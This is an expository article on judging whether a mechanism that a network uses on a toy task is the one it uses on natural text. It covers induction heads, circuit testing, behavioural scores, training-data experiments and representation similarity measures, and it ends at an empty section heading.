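# How to Judge Whether a Mechanism Found in a Toy Task Is the One a Network Uses on Natural Data

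## What it means to say that two mechanisms are the same

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Many of its most complete explanations concern toy tasks, which are small artificial tasks with known rules, such as modular addition (addition that wraps round, as the hours do on a clock) or checking whether the brackets in a string match. Natural data are data that no researcher generated from a rule, here mostly ordinary text. A mechanism is the parts of a network, and their interactions, that produce a given behaviour, described at a stated level of detail.

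Researchers who have explained a small network on a toy task often claim that a network trained on ordinary text does the same thing. Toy tasks are appealing to study because whoever wrote the rules knows what any solution has to compute, whereas nobody can write down the rules of English prose. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likewise started with the simplest models, hoping that the patterns they found would carry over to larger ones. But a claim that two networks do the same thing is hard to assess without defining "the same thing", which takes some vocabulary.

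### How a transformer computes

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual training objective, next-token prediction, in which the model predicts the token most likely to follow a given sequence. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that define its computation, and they stay fixed once training ends. The model's activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, and they differ from one input to the next.

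Elhage and colleagues describe the computation as a running total. An embedding turns each token into a vector, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. An unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

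One line of algebra covers a head. If $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what it copies from there. A separate pair of matrices determines $A$. So two heads can attend to exactly the same tokens and copy quite different information from them, and a matching attention pattern is only half of a matching head. The algebra has another awkward consequence for anyone comparing networks. One can rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model's behaviour does not change at all. Two networks can therefore differ in nearly every number and still perform the same computation.

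An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which raises that token's score as the next prediction. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the head raises the score of "Lovelace". This requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer to have already recorded, at the position of "Lovelace", that "Ada" came just before. The induction head then matches the new "Ada" against that record. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect if the mechanism requires heads in two different layers.

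### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a task. Its faithfulness is how well it alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour on that task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measure the shortfall as circuit error, the fraction of test inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. A circuit only locates the computation. On their account, a mechanistic explanation must also specify the algorithm and how its variables map onto the activations.

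Researchers find and test circuits mostly by interfering with the network. Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average to see what the network loses. This can understate the component's importance, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one (self-repair, or the Hydra effect).

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the network with the corresponding activation from another run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of inserting activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is", then checking whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. This identifies the components that carry the difference between the two prompts, but misses whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A patch becomes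 an interchange intervention when researchers compare its result with what a proposed algorithm predicts for the same swap.

A popular test task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Patching requires pairing each prompt with a second one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) created the second prompt by swapping the two names throughout, which changes the correct answer but not the grammar.

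Researchers also use patching to extract function vectors. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. A function vector is an activation, extracted from such prompts, that makes the model perform the examples' task when added to another run. Sun and Toneva extracted one from GPT-2 using prompts that pair words with their parts of speech. They shuffled the labels to spoil the examples, patched the original activations back in one attention head at a time, and averaged the outputs of the heads that had the largest effect.

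All of this treats heads and layers as the natural units, but they are imperfect ones. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, so two mechanisms that use the same head may not use it for the same function. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) surveys the techniques at more length.

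### Toy tasks, small models and the designs that compare them

A toy task is easy to confuse with a small model. The "toy transformers" of Elhage and colleagues have a simplified architecture, with two layers or fewer and mostly no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. But they learn regularities of ordinary English, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". IOI simplifies the task instead, using prompts made from a template, which researchers give to models with up to billions of parameters that learned from natural text. Sun and Toneva distinguish the two kinds of simplification. Their results suggest that the 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter members of Pythia, a family of open language models, solve IOI in the same way. If so, researchers can study IOI in the small model instead of the large one, but they still need separate evidence that IOI can stand in for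 ordinary text.

The comparison between toy and natural arises in several experimental designs, which hold different things fixed.

Researchers may train two separate networks, one on the toy task and one on text. The networks can share at most their architecture and size. Their weights all differ, so no component of one has an obvious counterpart in the other, and any difference between them could come from the data or from the random starting weights. The design therefore needs a baseline comparison between two networks that share their data and differ only in the random seed.

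Training one network on toy data first and then on text removes the problem of matching components between two networks. Pre-pretraining, which starts a language model on an artificial formal language, is an example. The third head of layer five is the same head before and after the switch, so researchers can track how it changes. However, the toy stage may have created the mechanism, so a control is needed to determine whether text alone would have produced it. The control is the same network, started from the same weights and trained only on text.

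A third option is to train a series of networks on mixtures ranging from all toy data to all text, with the same architecture and total amount of training. A mechanism that is still present when the mixture is nearly all text is a better candidate for the one used on natural data than a mechanism that disappears when the mixture is only a tenth text. Each mixture still produces a separate network, so comparing mechanisms across mixtures brings back the matching problem.

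Finally, one can give both kinds of input to a single trained network with its weights fixed. Sun and Toneva did this with GPT-2, comparing its processing of the part-of-speech prompts with its next-token prediction on 100 sentences of web text. Their score, congruity, runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when representation similarity alone does not distinguish the two kinds of processing. Over all tokens it was 0.48. It was no different from that average for articles and prepositions, but significantly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets. They had expected the higher scores because they thought these tokens depend mostly on syntax, though they chose the token groups by hand. If the result is right, an artificial task can share a mechanism with only part of a model's processing of text. But GPT-2 was trained on text, so this design can show which of its mechanisms an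 artificial prompt engages, but not what a network trained only on the toy task would have learned.

### The grain of description

Insertion sort and merge sort can both put the list [4, 1, 3, 2] in order. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already taken, so it holds [4], [1, 4], [1, 3, 4] and finally [1, 2, 3, 4]. Merge sort splits the list into [4, 1] and [3, 2], orders each half to get [1, 4] and [2, 3], and merges the halves. The two programs give the same result for every list. They are the same if we describe them only as putting a list in order, but different if we describe the lists they hold along the way, because merge sort never holds [1, 3, 4]. The grain of a description is how much detail it includes, and two mechanisms can match at a coarse grain but differ at a fine one.

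Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no single precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", so a better definition could not tell us which grain is the right one. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has a version that divides and a version that subtracts repeatedly. The subtracting version takes several steps to do what the other does in one, yet most mathematicians would call both of them Euclid's algorithm. On a Turing machine (a minimal theoretical computer) that counts in tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. Whether the two versions count as the same depends on the purpose, since someone running the program cares about its speed and someone using the algorithm in a proof cares about the idea behind it.

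Blass and colleagues also show that small differences between algorithms add up. Quicksort chooses one element of a list as a pivot and sorts the rest around it. A common variant uses the median of three elements as the pivot, and using five instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if the number grows until the median is taken over the whole list, finding the pivot is practically as hard as sorting. The same problem can arise in any argument that links a toy model to a large language model through a chain of intermediate networks, because each network may match the next fairly well while the first and last have little in common.

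Sun and Toneva prove that an investigator must fix the level of description before judging whether two neural networks share a mechanism. If two networks give the same outputs on a task and the investigator may choose any level of description, a match always exists, because the investigator can describe each network as a single step from input to output. At that level, claiming that the networks share a mechanism means only that they give the same outputs.

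Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting and look for duplicates. They built 100 networks from each program. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so accuracy could not separate them, but congruity could. It was high between networks built from the same program, averaged 0.43 within the sorting family, and fell to 0.01 between the sorting and the counting networks. The networks have two mechanisms if the grain is the family of programs, and six if it is the individual program.

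### What a perfect match would establish

We can use four kinds of evidence to judge whether two mechanisms are the same, and it helps to ask what each would prove if it were flawless.

Two networks that give identical outputs on every possible input compute the same function, but like the sorting programs, they could compute it by different steps. Tests cover only a finite sample of inputs, and a network trained on numbers may not accept English, so researchers often compare behavioural signatures instead. A behavioural signature is a pattern of outputs, errors, component scores or training curves that researchers treat as a sign of a particular mechanism.

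Representation similarity measures how alike two sets of activations are, up to some allowed transformation such as a rotation. A perfect score would mean that both networks hold the same information at the matching stage, but it would not show whether later layers use that information.

Two networks come closest to having what people usually mean by "the same mechanism" when their causal structures match perfectly, so that swapping any intermediate value would change the output of both exactly as one algorithm predicts. Whether they match depends on how detailed that algorithm is and on the alignment map, the function that assigns activations to the algorithm's variables. Even with a perfect match, a different algorithm may fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is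 true. They tested two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, each in several places in the network.

A network reuses components if the same heads and MLP layers carry out the computation on both kinds of input. Even if the overlap is complete, the components might combine differently on the two tasks. For example, a previous-token head can be part of an induction circuit and of other circuits. Reuse is also not a stricter version of the causal test, because two networks that share no weights can run the same algorithm.

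### Trott's five axes

It is unclear how far a finding about one model applies to another, even when both were trained on similar text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a mechanistic claim might generalize. On the functional axis, components correspond if they meet the same functional definition. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott suggests testing this by checking whether knocking out each circuit changes each model's behaviour in a similar way. The developmental axis is when a component appears in training, and the positional axis is how deep in the network it sits. The relational axis is which other components it works with, and the configurational axis is whether it corresponds to a particular region or structure in weight space. Trott considers only the functional axis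 strictly necessary, but thinks the others add confidence. Induction heads do well on the first four axes, and he knows of no one who has examined them on the fifth.

He tried the scheme on about the simplest component, the previous-token head, which he calls a "1-back" head. He used nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training. He ran ten English stories through each network and computed, for every head, the average share of a token's attention that goes to the token just before it.

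Strong 1-back attention emerged at about the same time across networks, around 1,000 training steps or roughly 2 billion tokens. The training curves of two networks correlated at 0.99 on average within a size and 0.95 across sizes. In larger models, this attention emerged somewhat earlier and rose more steeply to a higher peak. The heads' positions were much less regular. Even among the 14-million-parameter networks, the heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others.

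Trott measured where the heads attend but, as he acknowledges, did not test how they affect the predictions. All 36 networks also learned from the same data, so the check does not vary the training data, which is what changes between a toy task and ordinary text. The check is more useful as a baseline for how much a head's position varies. If a head appears at different depths in networks that differ only in their random seed, then finding it at different depths in a toy-trained and a text-trained network is poor evidence that their mechanisms differ. The agreement in timing is also weaker evidence than the correlation of 0.99 suggests. Trott cites studies in which several specialised circuits start to form between 2 and 10 billion tokens, so components with quite different functions can appear at about the same point in training.

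## Matching behaviour on test inputs and during training

Tracing a mechanism through the weights of a large network is laborious, so researchers usually look for its behavioural signature instead and turn that into a score they can compute for any network they study. The best-known example is the induction score.

### The induction score

Take seven tokens at random, except that one of them repeats: *cup, moss, red, fox, tin, oak, fox*. At the second "fox", an induction head should attend to "tin", because "tin" followed the first "fox". A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes there, averaged over many such sequences:

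$$\mathrm{IS}(l,h) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^{(l,h)}_{q,\,p+1}\right]$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ is the head, and $p$ and $q$ are the positions of the first and second occurrences of the repeated token. $A_{q,p+1}$ is the attention from position $q$ to position $p+1$. In the example, $p$ is 4 and $q$ is 7, so the score is the attention from position 7 to position 5.

A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $T$ tokens scores $1/T$, which is about 0.14 here and would be 0.01 for a sequence of 100 tokens. A previous-token head attends to "oak" and a head that looks for duplicates attends to the first "fox", so both score 0. A network needs only one good induction head, so a common summary is the highest score among its heads.

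The tokens have to be random because a head could get from "Ada" to "Lovelace" just by having learned that the two go together, whereas "fox" and "tin" have no such association. The distance between the two copies should also vary, because a head that always attended two tokens back would score 1 on the example without doing any induction.

The score also measures only where a head attends. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) require an induction head to do two things on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right token but lowered its logit. A test of attention alone would count these as induction heads.

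Even heads that meet both conditions can work differently. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues analysed, the induction head attends to "tin" by matching information that a previous-token head has written there. In GPT-2 they saw evidence of a second arrangement, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends from the second "fox" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The two arrangements are the same mechanism when described coarsely and different mechanisms when described in more detail. Both can have an induction score close to 1, so the score cannot distinguish them.

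Unlike the test, ordinary text also often requires more context than one matching token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "the", which many different nouns follow within a single text, so copying whatever came after the last "the" would often be wrong. To check whether heads that score highly on synthetic input matter on natural text, one can ablate them while the model reads it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports this check for OLMoE, an open language model. At places in web text where induction gives the right answer, ablating four induction heads reduced top-choice accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers, and reduced the score of the correct token 13.5 times as much. So these heads do perform induction on real text. But the test covered only places where induction works,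 so it does not measure how much of the model's prediction on text overall depends on them.

### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues used the signature to argue that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as any improvement in prediction as a text goes on, whether or not the text contains worked examples. They measured it using the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They subtracted the average loss at the 50th token of a text from the average loss at the 500th, so a larger drop means more in-context learning.

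"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models up to one with 13 billion parameters. All were trained on natural text, and most also on some computer code. The only toy element was the test with random tokens. The paper extrapolated from small models to large ones, but extrapolating from artificial data to text faces the same difficulties.

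In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The drop in loss used to measure it grew from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no abrupt improvement. The small models behaved the same way when Olsson and colleagues trained them only on books.

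Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so they also intervened. Their first intervention changed the architecture. Each position in a transformer has a key, a vector that attention heads match against when they decide where to attend. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key just before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

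The network learns $\alpha$ during training, and $\sigma$ keeps the blending weight between 0 and 1. The key at "tin" can now carry information about "fox" without an earlier head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with blended keys developed in-context learning, and two-layer models with blended keys developed it sooner than those without them.

The second intervention was ablation, which showed that nearly all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from the induction heads. This result is easy to interpret because such a model's output is almost a plain sum of each head's contribution, plus a term that depends only on the current token and so cannot carry anything from earlier in the text. This is no longer true in models with MLP layers, where removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer that received its output, even if the head had no real part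 in the task. For small models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues therefore rated their causal evidence that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning as medium, not strong.

They had no ablations for the large models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each removal takes more compute to evaluate, so the total compute grows faster than the model's size. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model over training, compared with 200 for each small one. Their evidence for the large models was therefore mostly correlational. The large models showed the same jump as the small ones, and induction heads formed at about the time of the jump.

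Olsson and colleagues point out that the jump and the induction heads could have a common cause. Models may learn at that moment to make heads in different layers work together, which would produce induction heads and other multi-head mechanisms at once. Large models have room for more of these other mechanisms. Induction heads could then account for most in-context learning in a small model but only a minor part of it in a large one, as later ablations suggest for few-shot tasks, and the training curves would look alike in both.

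Olsson and colleagues reply that all their measurements look similar from the smallest multi-layer models to the largest, so anyone who thinks the mechanism changes should explain where it changes and why the measurements don't show it. This is a fair challenge, but their own results weaken it. The drop in loss is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model already predicts the 50th token much better, so a further 0.4 nats is probably harder to gain, and they accept that additional mechanisms may account for it.

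### Hierarchical data, flat data and natural text

More recent work varies the training data. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) propose that induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect (self-repair) all arise in language models because the data is hierarchical, meaning it has hidden variables at more than one level. For instance, a document has a topic, each paragraph has a subject within it, and both affect the choice of words.

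Their theory starts from what an ideal predictor would have to do. Let $z$ be the document-level variable and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ separate stretches of the text. If the stretches are independent of one another once $z$ is known, then

$$\log p(z \mid x_{1:m}) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i(z, x_i) - \log p(x_{1:m})$$

where $e_i$ is the evidence about $z$ in stretch $i$. The predictor has to gather evidence from several places and add it up. Rohweder and colleagues identify induction heads with the gathering and function vectors with the resulting estimate of $z$. Several parts of the network end up estimating the same thing, so the loss of one does little harm, which would explain self-repair.

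The argument about self-repair needs extra assumptions about how training proceeds and how the output responds to overlapping estimates. The link to induction heads is looser, because the theorem requires a network to collect evidence from earlier in the text but not to do so by attending to whatever followed a repeated token. The evidence for that part of the claim comes from the experiments.

In the toy experiment, each training sequence has 128 tokens in 16 segments of eight. The hierarchical process picks one of four global states for the whole sequence and one of 16 local states for each segment. The first six tokens in a segment give evidence about its local state, the seventh is a cue token that is always the same, and the eighth is a query token that depends on both states. The flat process keeps this layout but drops the global state and averages its effect on the query token, so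 one segment doesn't help predict another. Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers. The two networks in each pair had the same random seed, but one was trained on the hierarchical process and the other on the flat process.

Besides the induction score, they computed a function vector score and two Hydra scores. For the function vector score, they took a layer's attention output at the end of the earlier segments, added it to a run on the last segment alone, and measured how much the correct query token's score rose. For the Hydra scores, they ablated either a single head (the headwise version) or a whole layer (the layerwise version) and measured how much more strongly a later layer then favoured the correct token.

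The induction, function vector and headwise Hydra scores were all higher in the hierarchical networks ($p < 0.001$), and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Effect sizes ranged from $d = 1.82$, for the headwise Hydra score at the end of training, to $d = 4.46$, for the function vector score over the whole of training. The difference in the layerwise Hydra score was weaker and was not significant after the correction. Rohweder and colleagues think this is because ablating a whole layer removes several heads whose effects partly cancel.

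Those values of $d$ are large, but they mostly measure how consistent the difference is across pairs, because $d$ is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of the differences. An average difference of 0.03 in induction score, with a standard deviation of 0.01, would give a $d$ of 3 even if neither network had a clear induction head. The raw curves matter more. In those curves, the flat networks stayed near zero on all three scores, while the hierarchical ones were well above them.

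It is less clear that hierarchy itself leads networks to learn induction. In the toy data, the cue token is the same in every segment, and the token after it depends mainly on the global state, which never changes within a sequence. Induction, which looks up what followed the earlier cues, is therefore a good way to predict what follows the current one. In the flat data it is nearly useless. So the experiment shows that networks learn induction when copying from the context improves prediction, and hierarchy is one way to produce data where it does.

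Rohweder and colleagues go further and call hierarchy absolutely necessary. But Tom Lieberum, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, reports that networks easily learn induction on a synthetic dataset with a context of only four tokens, which leaves little room for a hierarchy. He suspects that whether networks learn induction depends on how useful it is for the dataset.

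In the larger experiment, Rohweder and colleagues trained two 17-million-parameter transformers on 10 billion tokens each. One learned from n-gram data, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of tokens before it. The other learned from a probabilistic grammar that builds documents from sections, paragraphs and sentences, and varies which words are common from one document to the next. They compared both with OLMo-1B, an open language model trained on natural text.

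| Score | Toy networks, hierarchical against flat | N-gram network | Grammar network | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Clearly higher | No rise | Sharp rise near step 6,000 | Similar curve |
| Function vector | Clearly higher | None observed | Large rise after about step 6,000 | No measurement |
| Hydra, headwise | Clearly higher | No measurement | No measurement | No measurement |
| Hydra, layerwise | Weak difference | None observed | Present, stronger than in OLMo-1B | Present |

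The grammar network's induction curve levelled off a little earlier than OLMo-1B's and was steadier late in training. If each batch held 1,024 full sequences of 512 tokens, step 6,000 comes at about 3 billion tokens, inside the window that Olsson and colleagues found. This timing is suggestive, but Trott noted in a review of training curves that many kinds of specialised components form at about this point.

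To save computing time, Rohweder and colleagues did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, so the table has no comparison with natural text for them. For self-repair in OLMo-1B, they used only the layerwise score, although it was the weaker one in the toy setting, and they looked only at how each layer responds when the layer just before it is removed. Only induction has both a clear toy result and a measurement on a text-trained network.

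Even for induction, the comparison changes several things at once. OLMo-1B has about 60 times as many parameters as the grammar network and was trained on different data. The two synthetic datasets also differ in more than hierarchy. In the n-gram data, only the last few tokens help predict the next one, whereas in the grammar data, the earlier part of a document shows which words are common in it. A third dataset, with long-range repetition but no nesting, would help separate the effects of hierarchy and long-range repetition.

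### Changing the data by degrees

If networks are trained on only two kinds of data, any difference between the two might explain a difference in the networks. A graded series changes one property in small steps and holds the rest fixed, and it tests a hypothesis several times instead of once. The toy data of Rohweder and colleagues already contain a suitable property, the weight of the global state in choosing the query token, which they kept at 0.8. Someone could train networks at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If induction heads form because looking back is useful, the score should fall as the weight does, or collapse once looking back is no longer useful enough. A score that stayed high down to 0 would count against the explanation.

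A researcher can also vary repetition and nesting depth separately. If the induction score changes with the amount of repetition when nesting depth is fixed, but does not change with nesting depth when repetition is fixed, then hierarchy was only a proxy for repetition.

Experiments of this kind on full language models appear to be rare. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that most earlier studies of how induction heads form either used networks trained on synthetic tasks or changed the architecture or training objective as well as the data. It also notes that researchers seldom redesign the training data based on a known mechanism and then compare the results under the same computing budget. The 2026 study by Rohweder and colleagues varies the data, but it compares separate kinds of data with no steps in between.

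A smooth curve across a graded series does not prove that one mechanism persists. Suppose that networks trained on 0%, 50% and 100% natural text have top induction scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95. Heads that match on the preceding token might score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, while heads that use pointer arithmetic score 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95. One mechanism would then have replaced the other with little change in the top score. Smaller steps would not reveal the replacement, because every network in the series would still have at least one high-scoring head. The researcher would need to apply a test at each step that one mechanism passes and the other fails.

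### Similar scores from different mechanisms

An informal experiment with two tiny transformers shows that a good average score can guarantee little. Both had only attention layers and learned to predict 24-letter strings in which a random block of six letters appears four times in a row. One network had two layers, and the other had one layer with the blended keys that Olsson and colleagues invented. On new strings of the same kind, the one-layer network had a loss of 1.24 and the two-layer network had a loss of 1.40.

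The experimenter inspected the attention patterns and weights. The one-layer network seemed to copy mostly from the latest block, and the two-layer network from the first place where the current letter had appeared. This makes no difference on the training strings, because all the blocks are identical. So the experimenter made strings that start with two different blocks, such as XYZRST followed by ABCDEF, and measured the loss on the last 12 letters for two possible continuations.

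| Last 12 letters | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| First block, twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Second block, twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The two-layer network's loss of 6.42 is far worse than guessing uniformly among the 26 letters, which would give a loss of about 3.3. The one-layer network manages both continuations and slightly favours the recent block. This single pair of networks shows that such splits can happen, but not how often.

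The original losses were also less alike than they look. The letters in the first block are random, so no model can predict them, and this alone accounts for roughly 0.7 to 0.8 of each loss. Average loss often hides differences between mechanisms, because much of it comes from tokens that no mechanism could predict or that every mechanism predicts. The few tokens on which two mechanisms disagree barely affect it.

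Some unusual inputs, such as strings with doubled letters (AABBCC), don't help tell the two networks apart, though. The experimenter noticed that both networks lower the score of the letter they have just read, which is sensible because the next letter in a random block matches the current one only one time in 26. The experimenter correctly predicted from this that both would do badly on doubled letters, and each had a loss of 2.31. This shared behaviour is also a product of the toy task, because next-letter statistics in ordinary text are far from uniform.

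### Different heads for the same algorithm

A signature can also change while the mechanism stays the same at a coarser level of description. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They scored individual heads for specialised jobs, such as those of name-mover and successor heads. In the IOI task, a name-mover head attends to the correct name and copies it into the answer. A successor head raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".

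In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head stopped performing its function near the end of training, just as a head in a much later layer began performing it. Anyone following a single head's score would have concluded that the mechanism had disappeared, even though performance on the tasks held steady.

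Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm for IOI had changed too. They describe it as three steps. First, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads then use this to steer attention away from the repeated name. Finally, name-mover heads copy the other name, and copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one. For each step, they ablated the heads believed to carry it out and divided the effect on the answer by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced that step. Once the circuit had formed, these ratios were stable through training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

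"The same algorithm" here means that the same kinds of heads stay important at the same three steps. At a ratio of 50%, other heads account for half of the effect, and self-repair can make ablation a misleading measure of importance. The models also differ in finer details, such as the larger models' use of duplicate-token heads in the first step. These heads look for an earlier copy of the current token, and the 160-million-parameter model has none.

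Tigges and colleagues also caution that their tasks are simple and that all their models come from one family. The second caution seems justified, since *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that different model families solve IOI with different main attention patterns.

Experiments that train one network on toy data and then on text still need to match components between the two stages, because heads can swap roles during ordinary training. A fall in one head's score after the switch to text may mean only that another head has taken over its role. Before concluding that training on text has destroyed a mechanism, a researcher should score every head in the network and check whether the steps of the algorithm still matter.

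### Tests that separate one mechanism from another

A behavioural test is informative to the extent that its result would be likely if the network used the proposed mechanism and unlikely if it didn't. High accuracy on ordinary test inputs is weak evidence by this standard, as it was for the sorting and counting networks.

Errors can be better evidence than correct predictions. Olsson and colleagues compared their models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. Most of the changes involved repeated text. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" both times until then. Copying what followed "Mrs" earlier should make a model worse at exactly this word, while a general improvement at English should not. The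 mistake therefore rules out more explanations than the many correct predictions around it, although other ways of copying from context would also produce it, and Olsson and colleagues offer the passage as an anecdote.

Unusual inputs are most useful when they are chosen because the candidate mechanisms give different answers on them. The string with two different blocks is a good example, whereas the candidates agree on the doubled letters, so that input can't distinguish them. The two-block result is also much more convincing because the experimenter used the attention patterns to predict which network would copy which block before measuring the losses. With enough odd inputs, two networks will differ somewhere, and it is easy to make up an explanation afterwards. An explanation is better supported if it predicted the input and the direction of the difference beforehand, because that prediction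 could have failed.

A test of this sort could distinguish the two kinds of induction head. Suppose "fox" has already occurred several times, each time followed by a different token. A head that matches on the preceding token finds a full match at each of those followers. With pointer arithmetic, the earlier head divides its attention among the old copies of "fox" and passes on a blend of their positions, so the match with each one is weaker. On this simplified account, as the number of copies grows, attention to the followers should become more diffuse in a pointer-arithmetic head but not in a matching head. The standard induction score uses exactly one earlier copy, where the two heads behave alike.

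## Comparing internal representations

With behavioural tests, researchers must infer what happens between input and output. If they have access to the weights, they can instead record the activations of both networks and compute how similar the activations are. This requires no hypothesis about the mechanism, so it works even on networks that nobody has explained. But the similarity score depends on which differences the measure ignores and which items the researchers compare.

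### Regression, CKA and RSA

Suppose two networks process the same $n$ inputs. Let $X$ hold the activations of one layer of the first network, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ hold the activations of a layer of the second. We subtract each column's average from both matrices. The layers may have different widths, so we can't compare $X$ and $Y$ by subtracting one from the other.

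Linear regression finds the matrix $W$ that best predicts $Y$ from $X$, and the score is the share of the variance in $Y$ that this prediction captures:

$$R^2 = 1 - \min_W \frac{\lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Any reversible linear change to $X$, such as rotating it, stretching it in some directions or mixing its neurons, leaves the score the same because $W$ can undo it. The score isn't symmetric. If $X$ holds everything in $Y$ and more, $X$ predicts $Y$ perfectly but $Y$ does not fully predict $X$, so fitting both directions is worthwhile.

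Similarity measures that ignore every reversible linear change are uninformative when there are too few inputs. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a measure gives the same score whatever the activations are. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) recount this result, by Kornblith and colleagues, in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which compares the relations between inputs. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $XX^\top$ is the dot product of the activations on inputs $i$ and $j$. CKA treats the two tables of dot products as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

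$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations, reflecting them, reordering the neurons or scaling everything by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Stretching one direction more than another changes it, but only slightly if the stretch is mild, as *POUR* (2025) shows. A variant called RBF CKA replaces the dot product with a function that falls off with distance, so nearby points count most.

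Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses distances. It measures how far apart each pair of inputs lies in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big)$$

Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the whole set has no effect on the correlation. If the correlation uses ranks, any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order also has no effect.

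All three measures ignore rotations, as any comparison of residual streams should.

### A perfect score with different read-outs

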